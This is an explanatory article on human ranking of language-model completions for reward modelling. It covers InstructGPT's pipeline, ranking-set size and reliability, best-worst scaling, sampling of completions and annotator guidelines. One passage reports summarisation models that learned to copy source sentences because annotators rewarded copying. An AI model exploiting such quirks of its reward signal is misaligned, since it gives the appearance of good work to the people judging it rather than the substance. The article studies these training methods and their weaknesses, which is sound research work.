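# Human ranking of model completions for reward modelling: labour, ranking design and reliability

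## What rankings of completions are and what they train

To rank a model's completions, people read several answers it wrote to the same request and order them from best to worst. Developers train a second model on these rankings to score new answers roughly as the people would have, then use its scores to train the first model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most people first encountered its results through ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented case, OpenAI's InstructGPT.

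### One prompt, four completions

Suppose someone types "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" That text is the prompt. A language model picks its words with some randomness, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways. Each answer is a completion (some papers say "response" or "output"). The four completions below, and the judgment of each, are invented.

| | Completion | Annotator's rank | Reward model's score |
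|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blot it, don't rub. Cover the stain with salt for ten minutes, rinse in cold water, then wash as usual. | 1 | 1.8 |
| B | Red wine owes its colour to anthocyanins, pigments that bind to cotton. | 3 | −0.6 |
| C | Put the shirt through a hot wash and tumble-dry it. | 4 | −2.1 |
| D | Blot it and rinse in cold water. | 2 | 0.9 |

The person who judges the completions is called the annotator, or "labeler" in many papers. This annotator put A first because it is correct and complete, D second because it is correct but lacks detail, B third because it is true but unhelpful, and C last because heat tends to set the stain. The ordering A, D, B, C is a ranking. Some projects also allow ties.

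A pair is two completions of the same prompt with a judgment of which is better. The ranking above contains six: A over D, A over B, A over C, D over B, D over C and B over C. A ranking of K completions without ties contains K(K−1)/2 pairs. Another annotator might reasonably put D above A, since D is quicker to read and does what the prompt asks, and nothing in the prompt determines which of the two is better. That would reverse only the first pair and leave the other five unchanged.

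The last column comes from the reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer, which would pick the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number for a prompt and completion together. Developers train it on the pairs so that the better completion in each pair tends to get the higher number. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score in the table would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged 0. The reward model is useful because it can score completions that no annotator has read.

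The language model that wrote A to D is called the policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Here the action is choosing the next piece of text.

### The three stages of training

After pretraining, a language model has learned to continue text rather than to answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large model of this kind with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and ends with the statement that 2009 began on a Thursday.

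In the first of the three stages, developers address this by training the model to imitate good answers that annotators have written, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes several completions for each of a new set of prompts, about 33,000 for InstructGPT. Annotators rank the completions, and the developers train the reward model on the rankings. Developers collect rankings rather than more demonstrations because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. They can therefore use rankings to teach a model things that annotators recognise but could not produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do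 backflips, which nobody could have demonstrated to it. The training used 900 judgments of which of two attempts looked better, and these took less than an hour of a person's time.

At the third stage the policy receives a prompt, writes a completion and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm, in InstructGPT's case proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring completions become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is not quite the bare score. For a prompt x and a completion y it is

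r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the completion, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model from the first stage gave to it, and β sets how much the difference counts. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the main reason for it: the reward model has only seen text of a certain kind, and its scores are not to be trusted far outside it.

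Annotators do no work at this last stage because paying them to read every completion would cost too much. InstructGPT's third set of prompts, about 31,000 of them, had no human labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million completions to train the policy, but only 5,000 human judgments for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for their hardest.

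A drawback is that the policy learns whatever the judgments happened to reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and some annotators used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The annotators preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people, but the researchers were less satisfied with them.

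Developers can repeat the second and third stages, ranking completions from the improved policy and training a new reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their rankings were of completions from first-stage models. Annotators preferred the models trained on demonstrations to plain GPT-3, and preferred the models trained on rankings to both. They even preferred a model trained on rankings with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

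Human rankings are now one of several signals used for this purpose, and Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training". In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer. For open-ended tasks, an AI judge can grade completions against a rubric, a written list of criteria, as Shan and Shao (2026) describe in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. AI models also make preference judgments in place of people. Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest models, but Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers.

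### Why annotators compare instead of scoring

Marking each completion out of ten would show the distances between completions as well as their order, and the marks could be compared across prompts. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for an absolute number in early experiments, but found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Christiano and colleagues had already met the same difficulty with clips of robots, and give it as their main reason for using comparisons. Neither team published figures on this, and Ziegler and colleagues report it in a footnote, so it is best read as the experience of people who tried both methods.

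Christiano and colleagues also tested whether learning suffers when it has only comparisons to go on. They replaced the human with a simulated judge that knew the true reward of every clip, and had it either indicate which of two clips had earned more or give the exact totals. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied a great deal in size and were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the team had reduced the rewards to little more than plus or minus, neither method was consistently better. Ziegler and colleagues, also using synthetic tasks, found comparisons almost as useful as scores. So little is lost by using comparisons even when the alternative is flawless scores, and scores from humans contain errors.

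In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They had a model write memos, checklists and similar documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order in advance. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the documents, alternating from task to task between comparing pairs and awarding points under a detailed rubric.

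Pooled over all the lawyers who judged a task, the comparisons closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The correlation for rubric scores was 0.150. Comparing was also faster, at a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

These numbers somewhat overstate the advantage of comparison. Pooling averages out individual error, and the gap between single judgments is much smaller. The lawyers' comparisons favoured the better document 67% of the time and their rubric scores 54%, where chance is 50%. The better documents were also longer. When Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 further pairs with the lengths reversed, they estimated that about two thirds of the above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. This could be a bias, but it need not be,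 since a more thorough legal analysis often takes more words. The experiment supports comparison as a quick way to recover an order, but a rubric with many separate items differs from a single mark out of ten, so it does not test the exact choice that Ziegler and colleagues faced.

Comparisons discard information. The ranking A, D, B, C does not record whether A is much better than D or barely better, or whether A is any good. As Lambert points out, a preferred completion is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. If all four completions had recommended a hot wash, which would ruin the shirt, an annotator could still have ranked them by wording, and the reward model would have learned to score the best-worded one highest. Partly for this reason, many projects also collect scores. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate the overall quality of outputs from 1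 to 7, but they trained the reward model on the rankings, and that remains the common practice.

### From two clips to nine completions

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips rather than text. They showed each annotator two clips from an Atari game or a robot simulation, each one to two seconds long. The annotator could prefer either clip, call them equally good or decline to compare them, in which case the team dropped the pair. A judgment took three to five seconds on average. With very short clips, people spent much of their judging time working out what was going on, so the team chose the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the time.

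Judging text also takes a fixed amount of time, because the annotator must read the prompt first. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed four completions at once and asked for the best one, which spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more completions. The answer gives three pairs, each with the winner preferred to one of the others, but doesn't show how the other three rank against each other. In the wine stain example, an annotator would have picked A, and the bad advice in C would have been treated the same as the thin but correct answer in D.

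A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, went back to comparing pairs. They asked annotators to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post and released 64,832 of these comparisons. Their main concern was quality, because in the 2019 project the annotators' idea of a good summary had differed from the researchers' own. This time they sent out the work in large batches, trained the annotators closely and kept checking that annotators and researchers agreed.

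For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine completions of each prompt and asked for a full ranking, "in order to speed up comparison collection". Ranking four completions gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, and the annotator only has to read the prompt once. With nine, though, the annotator still has to read every completion and keep track of which is which while ranking them.

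## How many completions to show at once

Ouyang and colleagues gave speed as their only reason for showing four to nine completions. They did not explain why they stopped at nine or how they decided which prompts got more completions. How much time an annotator saves by reading the prompt only once depends on whether one counts pairs or information, because the number of pairs in a ranking grows much faster than the information the annotator provides.

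### What one prompt yields

| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied pairs, K(K−1)/2 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Possible orders without ties, K! | 2 | 24 | 362,880 |
| Information in the order, log₂(K!) | 1 bit | 4.6 bits | 18.5 bits |
| Judgments needed at worst | 1 | 5 | 21 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Six pairs carry fewer than six bits because some results follow from others. In the wine stain example, once the annotator has put A over D and D over B, A over B adds no information.

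The last row assumes the annotator works by binary insertion. They keep a sorted list and compare each new completion with the middle one, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until only one place is left. The ninth completion has nine possible places, so finding the right one takes up to four judgments. Real annotators are less systematic, but this is a fair estimate of the work a careful one has to do.

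Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the prompt takes 60 seconds to read, each completion 45 seconds and each judgment 10 seconds.

| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 160 s | 290 s | 675 s |
| Time per implied pair | 160 s | 48 s | 19 s |
| Time per bit | 160 s | 63 s | 37 s |
| Time per completion | 80 s | 73 s | 75 s |

Showing nine completions instead of two cuts the labelling time per pair by a factor of more than eight, but the time per bit of information by a factor of only about four. This is because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of completions, K, while the information in the ranking grows roughly as K log K. The time per completion barely changes, though it rises slightly between four and nine completions because each new one takes more judgments to place.

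Most of the time saved by showing more completions at once comes from reading each completion once and using it in several comparisons. Even if the prompt took no time to read, the time per bit would fall from 100 seconds at K = 2 to 33 at K = 9.

In 675 seconds, the annotator could instead judge two completions for each of four prompts. This gives only four pairs, compared with 36 from the long ranking. But the 36 are much less than nine times as useful, because pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, while the four pairs come from different prompts.

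### Asking for less than a full ranking

An annotator who sees K completions can rank all of them or pick only the best, which takes the least work. Picking the best and the worst falls between the two.

| What the annotator gives | Pairs | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best | K−1 | 3 | 8 |
| The best and the worst | 2K−3 | 5 | 15 |
| A full ranking | K(K−1)/2 | 6 | 36 |

The formula in the second row adds the K−1 pairs that the best completion wins to the K−1 pairs that the worst one loses, then subtracts one because the best-worst pair is counted twice. With four completions, this leaves one pair undecided. If an annotator marked A as best and C as worst for the wine stain, the undecided pair would be B and D.

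Language researchers have used this method, called best-worst scaling, for years. Louviere developed it in 1991, and *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) describes using it with sets of four to measure how strongly a text expresses an emotion. Each item appears in several sets, and its score comes from how often people choose it as best and as worst. About 2N sets of four are enough to score N items reliably, so each item appears in eight sets on average.

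*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared the two methods on the sentiment of words and phrases. It measured split-half reliability, which is how well scores computed from one half of the annotations match scores computed from the other half. Best-worst scaling was more reliable, and its advantage was largest when there were few annotations per item. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) used best-worst scaling to rank pairs of sentences by how related their meanings are, in a range of African and Asian languages. Its split-half reliability ran from 0.64 to 0.96, depending on the dataset.

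These results apply only partly to reward modelling. The items were words, phrases and sentences, which take a few seconds to read. A completion normally appears in only one set, so it does not get the repeated judgments that make best-worst scores stable. The 2017 test also compared best-worst scaling with rating scales, not full rankings. At K = 4 best-worst and a full ranking hardly differ, since one more judgment completes the order. At K = 9 best-worst saves a lot of work but leaves the order of 21 of the 36 pairs unknown.

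Asking annotators only for the best completion is still common. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. In each comparison, the annotator picked the best of four completions, which gives three of the six pairs that a full ranking would. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. Zhang and colleagues say such datasets usually include at most four completions per comparison, so InstructGPT's nine now looks unusual.

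In theory, asking people to pick the best of ever larger sets may not help much. Larger sets would help if every choice were correct, because sorting n items would then take on the order of n log n / log m choices from sets of m. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) allows for mistakes, using a standard model in which people choose each item with a probability proportional to its merit. In the worst case, the number of choices needed to recover the full order then grows at the same rate for every set size, although the constants can differ. Larger sets can still reduce the work of finding the top few items. Picking the best of K is therefore a sensible way to find the best completion but a poor way to rank the rest. The theorem counts choices but not reading time, which developers were trying to save.

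### What limits K

At 45 seconds each, nine completions take almost seven minutes to read. An annotator who reaches the ninth has to remember the first or go back to it, and a batch of such tasks is tiring. Long completions make both problems worse. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) provides some evidence on length from translation. Annotators who saw two translations side by side agreed most on the shortest segments, but agreement did not fall steadily with length, and the longest segments did not always have the lowest agreement.

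A larger set is also harder to rank because its members are closer together in quality. Suppose the quality of a model's completions follows a bell curve. Two completions drawn at random differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. With four completions, the average gap between neighbours in the ranking is 0.73 at either end and 0.59 in the middle. With nine, it is 0.55 at the ends and 0.27 around the middle, about a quarter of the gap between two random completions.

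Close comparisons provide little information because annotators often get them wrong. A judgment that is right 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time provides 0.03. A ranking of nine completions can provide at most 18.5 bits, but a fallible annotator's ranking will provide far less, with the greatest loss in the middle of the order.

People's rankings often show this pattern. Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, analysed 5,000 rankings of the same ten kinds of sushi, each by a different restaurant customer in Japan. Fatty tuna at the top and cucumber roll at the bottom were clearly separated from the rest. In the best-fitting model, a customer would rank fatty tuna above second-placed ordinary tuna 69% of the time, but ordinary tuna above third-placed shrimp only 55% of the time. Many neighbouring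 pairs in the middle of the ranking were close to even.

With sushi, the uncertainty comes from differences in taste. Mao and colleagues also studied a task with a right answer, in which people ordered four pictures by the number of dots in them. Accuracy dropped markedly in the middle of the order when the pictures differed by only three dots out of about 200, but not when the differences were larger. Annotators ranking completions face both difficulties, since their tastes differ and they can also misjudge the completions.

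The middle ranks are not always the least accurate. In a third task, people ordered four sliding-tile puzzles by how many moves each was from its solution, and accuracy fell steadily from the nearest puzzle to the farthest. But *Exponential-Family Random Graph Models for Rank-Order Relational Data* (2012) reports another case in which the middle ranks were the least accurate, where people ranked their acquaintances by how much they interacted and researchers checked the rankings against observed interaction.

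In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared long answers from six language-model systems, several of them similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the analysis included only three clearly different systems, one good, one middling and one poor. The increase could come from having fewer systems, larger gaps in quality, or both. But a developer who raises K while sampling from a single model makes both factors less favourable, because there are more completions to compare and smaller gaps between them.

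In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had people rank answers from 13 models at once, well over nine. They used trial rounds to choose six workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker ranked the models' answers to 50 questions, split into five batches to avoid overwhelming them. Ranking the 13 answers to a question took 5.8 minutes on average, or under half a minute per answer.

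Koo and colleagues measured agreement with rank-biased overlap. This method compares the top item of two rankings, then the top two, the top three and so on, and finds the share of items they have in common each time. It averages these shares, with most of the weight on the first few places. Identical rankings score about 1. The six workers averaged 0.54, and individual pairs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

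Two long rankings overlap somewhat by chance. By Koo and colleagues' formula, two random orderings of 13 answers would average about 0.31, so the workers agreed more than chance but were far from giving the same order. Koo and colleagues think the size of the task may have lowered the quality of the rankings, but their design cannot confirm this. They had other workers judge the answers in pairs and converted the results into rankings, which agreed less well, at 0.39 in the version without misleading hints. But each of those rankings came from a random sample of 15 pairs, so the low figure is weak evidence about whether pairs are easier to judge.

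### Tests with different numbers on screen

No published experiment seems to have measured how the reliability of human rankings changes with the number of language-model completions ranked at once. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls rankings more informative than pairs and "similarly easy for collection", but its only source for this is the InstructGPT paper, which did not test it.

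The nearest thing to a direct test is *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), in which professional translators judged ten Japanese translations of each English text, nine by machines and one by a person. The translators saw one, two, three or four versions at a time. They marked the errors in each and scored it from 0 to 100, so the study tested scoring with the alternatives in view, not ranking.

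| Versions on screen | Time per segment | Average difference between two annotators' scores | Average difference when one annotator scored the same version twice | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Adding a second version gave nearly all the time saving, and adding a fourth made the work slightly slower. In the invented example above, the time per completion also levels off almost immediately. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three versions, the number at which annotators agreed most with one another. When asked for the most they could handle at once, two annotators said two, three said three and one said four.

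The case for showing three versions at once rather than two or four is not strong. The margins of error for agreement between annotators barely overlap, and annotators were most consistent with themselves at four. Part of the time saving may reflect less thorough work, since annotators marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several versions. The time per error marked fell only from 40.5 seconds with one version to 35.3 with three. Having a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a version's score by only about half a point out of 100.

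Two studies outside language have similar findings on speed. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared ways of collecting the opinions that guide an optimisation program, and found no significant difference in decision time per item between judging pairs and ordering a list. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users judged the behaviour of simulated agents either in pairs or in groups, for equal lengths of time. Judging in groups led to better-trained agents in seven of ten sessions, with an average reward of 1,043 against 648. The advantage disappeared when the researchers simulated the experiment with the number of preferences held fixed. Groups helped because people could express more preferences in the same time, not because the preferences were more useful.

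On this evidence, showing three or four completions at once gets most of the saving in time per completion. The reason to show nine would have to be the extra pairs, many of which compare completions from the middle of the ranking.

Developers who want to order more completions without a long ranking can split them into smaller, overlapping sets. For a benchmark of Chinese reward models, *Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) collected five completions per prompt and grouped them into five overlapping sets of three. Different annotators ranked the sets independently. If the five completions are arranged in a ring and each set contains three neighbours, all ten pairs appear at least once and five appear twice.

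The annotators' answers can then contradict one another, with A ranked over B, B over C and C over A. Wen and colleagues look for such loops, merge the completions in each loop into a single tied group, and sort the result into a ranking with ties. Annotators have to read each completion several times, so this method is slower. With the illustrative times used above, ranking five sets of three would take 1,125 seconds, against 365 for one ranking of five. But nobody has to keep more than three completions in mind at once, and the contradictions show where the ranking is unreliable.

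### Where the completions come from

The choice of completions matters as much as their number, because a reward model can only learn from differences between the completions that annotators saw. If none of the answers about the wine stain had recommended a hot wash, the model would have learned nothing about hot washes from the ranking.

The simplest method is to sample several times from one policy. How much the samples differ depends partly on the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. The model divides its raw score for each possible next word by the temperature, then turns the results into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes the likely words even likelier. Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, which Ziegler and colleagues used for their tasks on writing style, the second word's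 probability drops to about 4%. Lowering the temperature makes the text more coherent and the samples more alike.

Similar completions are hard to rank. When members of Ziegler's team picked the best of four samples, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They attributed much of the disagreement to pairs of similar outputs. Such pairs are still useful because a policy in training mostly produces similar completions, and the reward model has to distinguish between them.

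Sampling from several models gives a wider spread of quality. InstructGPT's rankings covered completions from more than one version of the policy, and Wen and colleagues drew theirs from a dozen open and commercial models, ranging from small ones that sometimes produced garbled Chinese to GPT-4. Annotators can rank such a set more easily, but many pairs then contrast a good model's completion with a bad model's. A reward model could rank these correctly using crude signs of quality, without learning to distinguish between two good answers.

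Using more models doesn't guarantee more variety in the content of the answers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between four model-generated answers to each prompt, three of them curated to reflect different values. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' answers in English nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and away from tradition and from economic and physical security. These answers matched only 41% of the people's preferences. Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" may want an answer that draws on their faith, but an annotator can't express that preference if none of the completions do so.

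To make completions more varied, Zhang and colleagues have one model write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then make each answer differ from the others, which it cannot do when the answers are sampled independently. The share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and for security-minded values it rose from 30% to 53%.

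They also tested whether a model could learn from such sets. An AI judge, programmed to favour one kind of value, picked the winners from three kinds of set: independent samples from one model, independent samples from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from one model. The researchers then trained models on the judge's choices. Models trained on independent samples, even from 21 models, reflected the favoured value barely more than before. Those trained on varied answers beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge picked the winners and assessed the results, the experiment shows that the varied sets made the preference learnable, but it doesn't measure what models would learn from real annotators.

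Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation. Annotators saw three deliberately varied answers and one that Meta's Llama model wrote without special instructions. Such a set shows which values an annotator prefers and how the model's usual answer compares with the alternatives. It can't show which of two ordinary answers is better, because it contains only one.

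## The ranking page and the instructions

After choosing the completions, developers have to decide what to ask annotators about them and what annotators should do when one completion is more useful and another more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots and excerpts from the instructions for InstructGPT, which show what a single task involved.

### One task, page by page

The annotator began by reading the prompt and working out what its writer wanted. Some prompts were plain instructions, such as "Write a story about a wise frog". Others only implied the task, for example by giving several film reviews with their sentiment and then one without, or by breaking off after the first line of a story. If the task was very unclear, the annotator could skip it. About 8% of the prompts in the ranking data are labelled ambiguous. Annotators could also misread a prompt without noticing,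 since OpenAI's customers had written about four fifths of the prompts and the annotators had only the text to go on.

The annotator then saw the completions one at a time, rated each from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answered yes/no questions about it. The questions covered whether the completion failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. Earlier in the project, annotators answered a broader question about whether the completion was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped it because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the text.

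The published screenshot shows eight yes/no questions and an overall rating for each completion. Labelers must therefore give 81 answers for nine completions before they start ranking, which uses up some of the time that ranking many completions at once is supposed to save.

After rating each completion, the annotator saw them all together and placed them in columns, which run from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)" in the screenshot. Several could share a column, and Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between completions of similar quality, though they later left tied pairs out of the training data. Because the ratings came first, annotators had considered each completion before comparing any. The ratings probably also influenced the ranking, since someone who has just given one answer a 6 and another a 4 is unlikely to rank the second higher.

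### When criteria conflict

According to the instructions, completions should be helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful completion follows the user's intention, answers the question they meant to ask and doesn't ramble. A truthful one avoids false or misleading statements and corrects any false premise in the question. A harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm, including through bad real-world advice.

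Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user while annotators were producing training data, but prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations because these were what the researchers "really care about".

As an exception to the evaluation rules, annotators were to prefer a much more helpful completion that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. If two completions were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators were to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or mark them as tied if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

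Suppose the prompt is "What can I make with last night's leftover rice?" The completions and ranks below are invented.

| | Completion | Rank with helpfulness first | Rank under the evaluation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A clear recipe for egg fried rice, with a false aside that the dish comes from Italy | 1 | 1 |
| F | "Fried rice, rice pudding or a rice salad." | 3 | 2 |
| G | A clear recipe for rice salad that recommends leaving the rice on the counter all day first | 2 | 4 |
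| H | "Rice is a staple food for billions of people." | 4 | 3 |

When helpfulness comes first, the two full recipes rank above the bare list, and H comes last because it doesn't answer the question. Under the evaluation rules, G drops to the bottom because bacteria multiply in cooked rice at room temperature and can cause food poisoning. E stays on top only because the exception applies, since E is much more useful than F, its error is trivial and cooking is not a high-stakes field. Without the exception, a strict reading of the rules would put both F and H above E.

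Two of the six pairs, G against F and G against H, reverse order between the columns. A reward model trained on the first column would learn to score the unsafe recipe above the safe list. Ouyang and colleagues accepted this risk because the alternative was to teach the model to refuse some requests. They expected different applications to need different limits, and worried that the model would also refuse innocent requests.

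The rules still leave a lot to the annotator's judgement. Annotators could disagree about whether the mistake about Italy is slight, or whether a recipe that makes people ill is helpful at all. All 19 annotators who replied to a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions were clear, but they may still have applied them differently.

Stiennon and colleagues had given their annotators looser guidance for comparing summaries. They listed six qualities in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to style. They told annotators that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another, and that they would learn through practice and feedback. In one published example, a bride writes on Reddit that she is anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary covers more of her situation but wrongly says she has doubts about trying on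 dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. Stiennon and colleagues picked this case to show how hard the trade-off can be, so it is not typical.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) put their criteria in strict order: following instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers were equal on all of these, they told annotators to choose the shorter one, which works against any tendency to reward length. A strict order removes one source of disagreement, but only when annotators judge each criterion in the same way.

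### Confidence scales, forced choices and marked passages

Stiennon and colleagues also had annotators read each summary, and write down what they took it to mean, before they saw the original post. Someone who already knows the story can fill in what a vague summary leaves out, so reading the summary first exposed ambiguities that annotators might otherwise have missed.

The annotators then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one was better. People use such scales differently, so the researchers found a separate confidence cut-off for each annotator, above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time. They used only the judgments above the cut-off to select reward models, but trained on all of them because the low-confidence judgments were less useful but still helped.

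In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators marked one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal choices and make people look harder at small differences. Each pair went to several annotators, and for 22% of pairs the average of their choices still rounded to zero, which amounts to a tie. The researchers left these pairs out of training.

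The meaning of "much better" can also vary between teams. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale for 40,476 pairs and asked annotators to explain each choice in one or two sentences. Annotators from Scale AI mostly rated one answer as clearly better, while those from Translated, who handled the languages other than English, more often gave cautious ratings. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, and the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers. Lambert notes that developers often reduce strength of preference to a better-or-worse signal for training, which makes the differences between teams matter less.

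Annotators can also mark the parts of a completion they like or dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators do this for pairs of long answers, tick reasons from a list and then choose the better answer. This took only 9% longer than just choosing the better answer. The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer but only 0.5 liked ones. Their agreement on which answer was better was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They hardly ever marked exactly the same passages, though someone who leaves a passage unmarked may still agree with the criticism of it.

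A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one, and each new version counted as better than the one before, though nobody checked that it was. In human comparisons, a model trained on these sequences reached an Elo score of 1,634, against 1,465 for one trained on ordinary choices between two answers. (Elo scores are calculated from wins and losses, as in chess.) The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests that asking people what is wrong with an answer can be a better use of their time than asking only which answer is better.

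### Do ratings and rankings agree?

InstructGPT's annotators both rated and ranked every completion, which would be redundant if the two methods always gave the same order. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether they do, using 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. One group of 13 crowd workers scored the answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences by checking which answer in each pair scored higher. The paper reports that the two methods conflicted in 58% of human comparisons, but its table of human results gives 59.4%, and the 58% figure matches its table for an AI judge.

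Most of these conflicts are mild. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) ran a similar comparison on 720 items, each a conversation with two possible replies. Their 33 annotators, students on a graduate computer science course, did both tasks on the same items at different times.

| | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
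| Who rated and who compared | Different people | The same people |
| Same verdict from both methods | 41% | 60% |
| A tie from one method only | 45% | 28% |
| Opposite verdicts | 14% | 12% |

Opposite verdicts are uncommon in both studies. Most mismatches are cases where one method separated two answers and the other did not. Some of these are unavoidable because two answers often get the same score on a seven-point scale.

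In the study by Bansal and colleagues, much of the conflict between ratings and rankings may also be ordinary disagreement between people. One person's choices had 62.7% agreement with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Ratings and rankings had 63% agreement when scored the same way. Changing both the person and the method therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing only the person.

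The students' results are harder to interpret. Each student's scores and preferences matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than two students' preferences matched each other (59%). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and preferences may measure related but different things. They also found that the items students disagreed on most were mostly different in the two formats. But the results would look much the same if people are inconsistent when judging close pairs, especially with only two annotators per item.

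People sometimes change their answers even when the method stays the same. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, and individual experts gave the same answer to repeated pairs 78% to 93% of the time.

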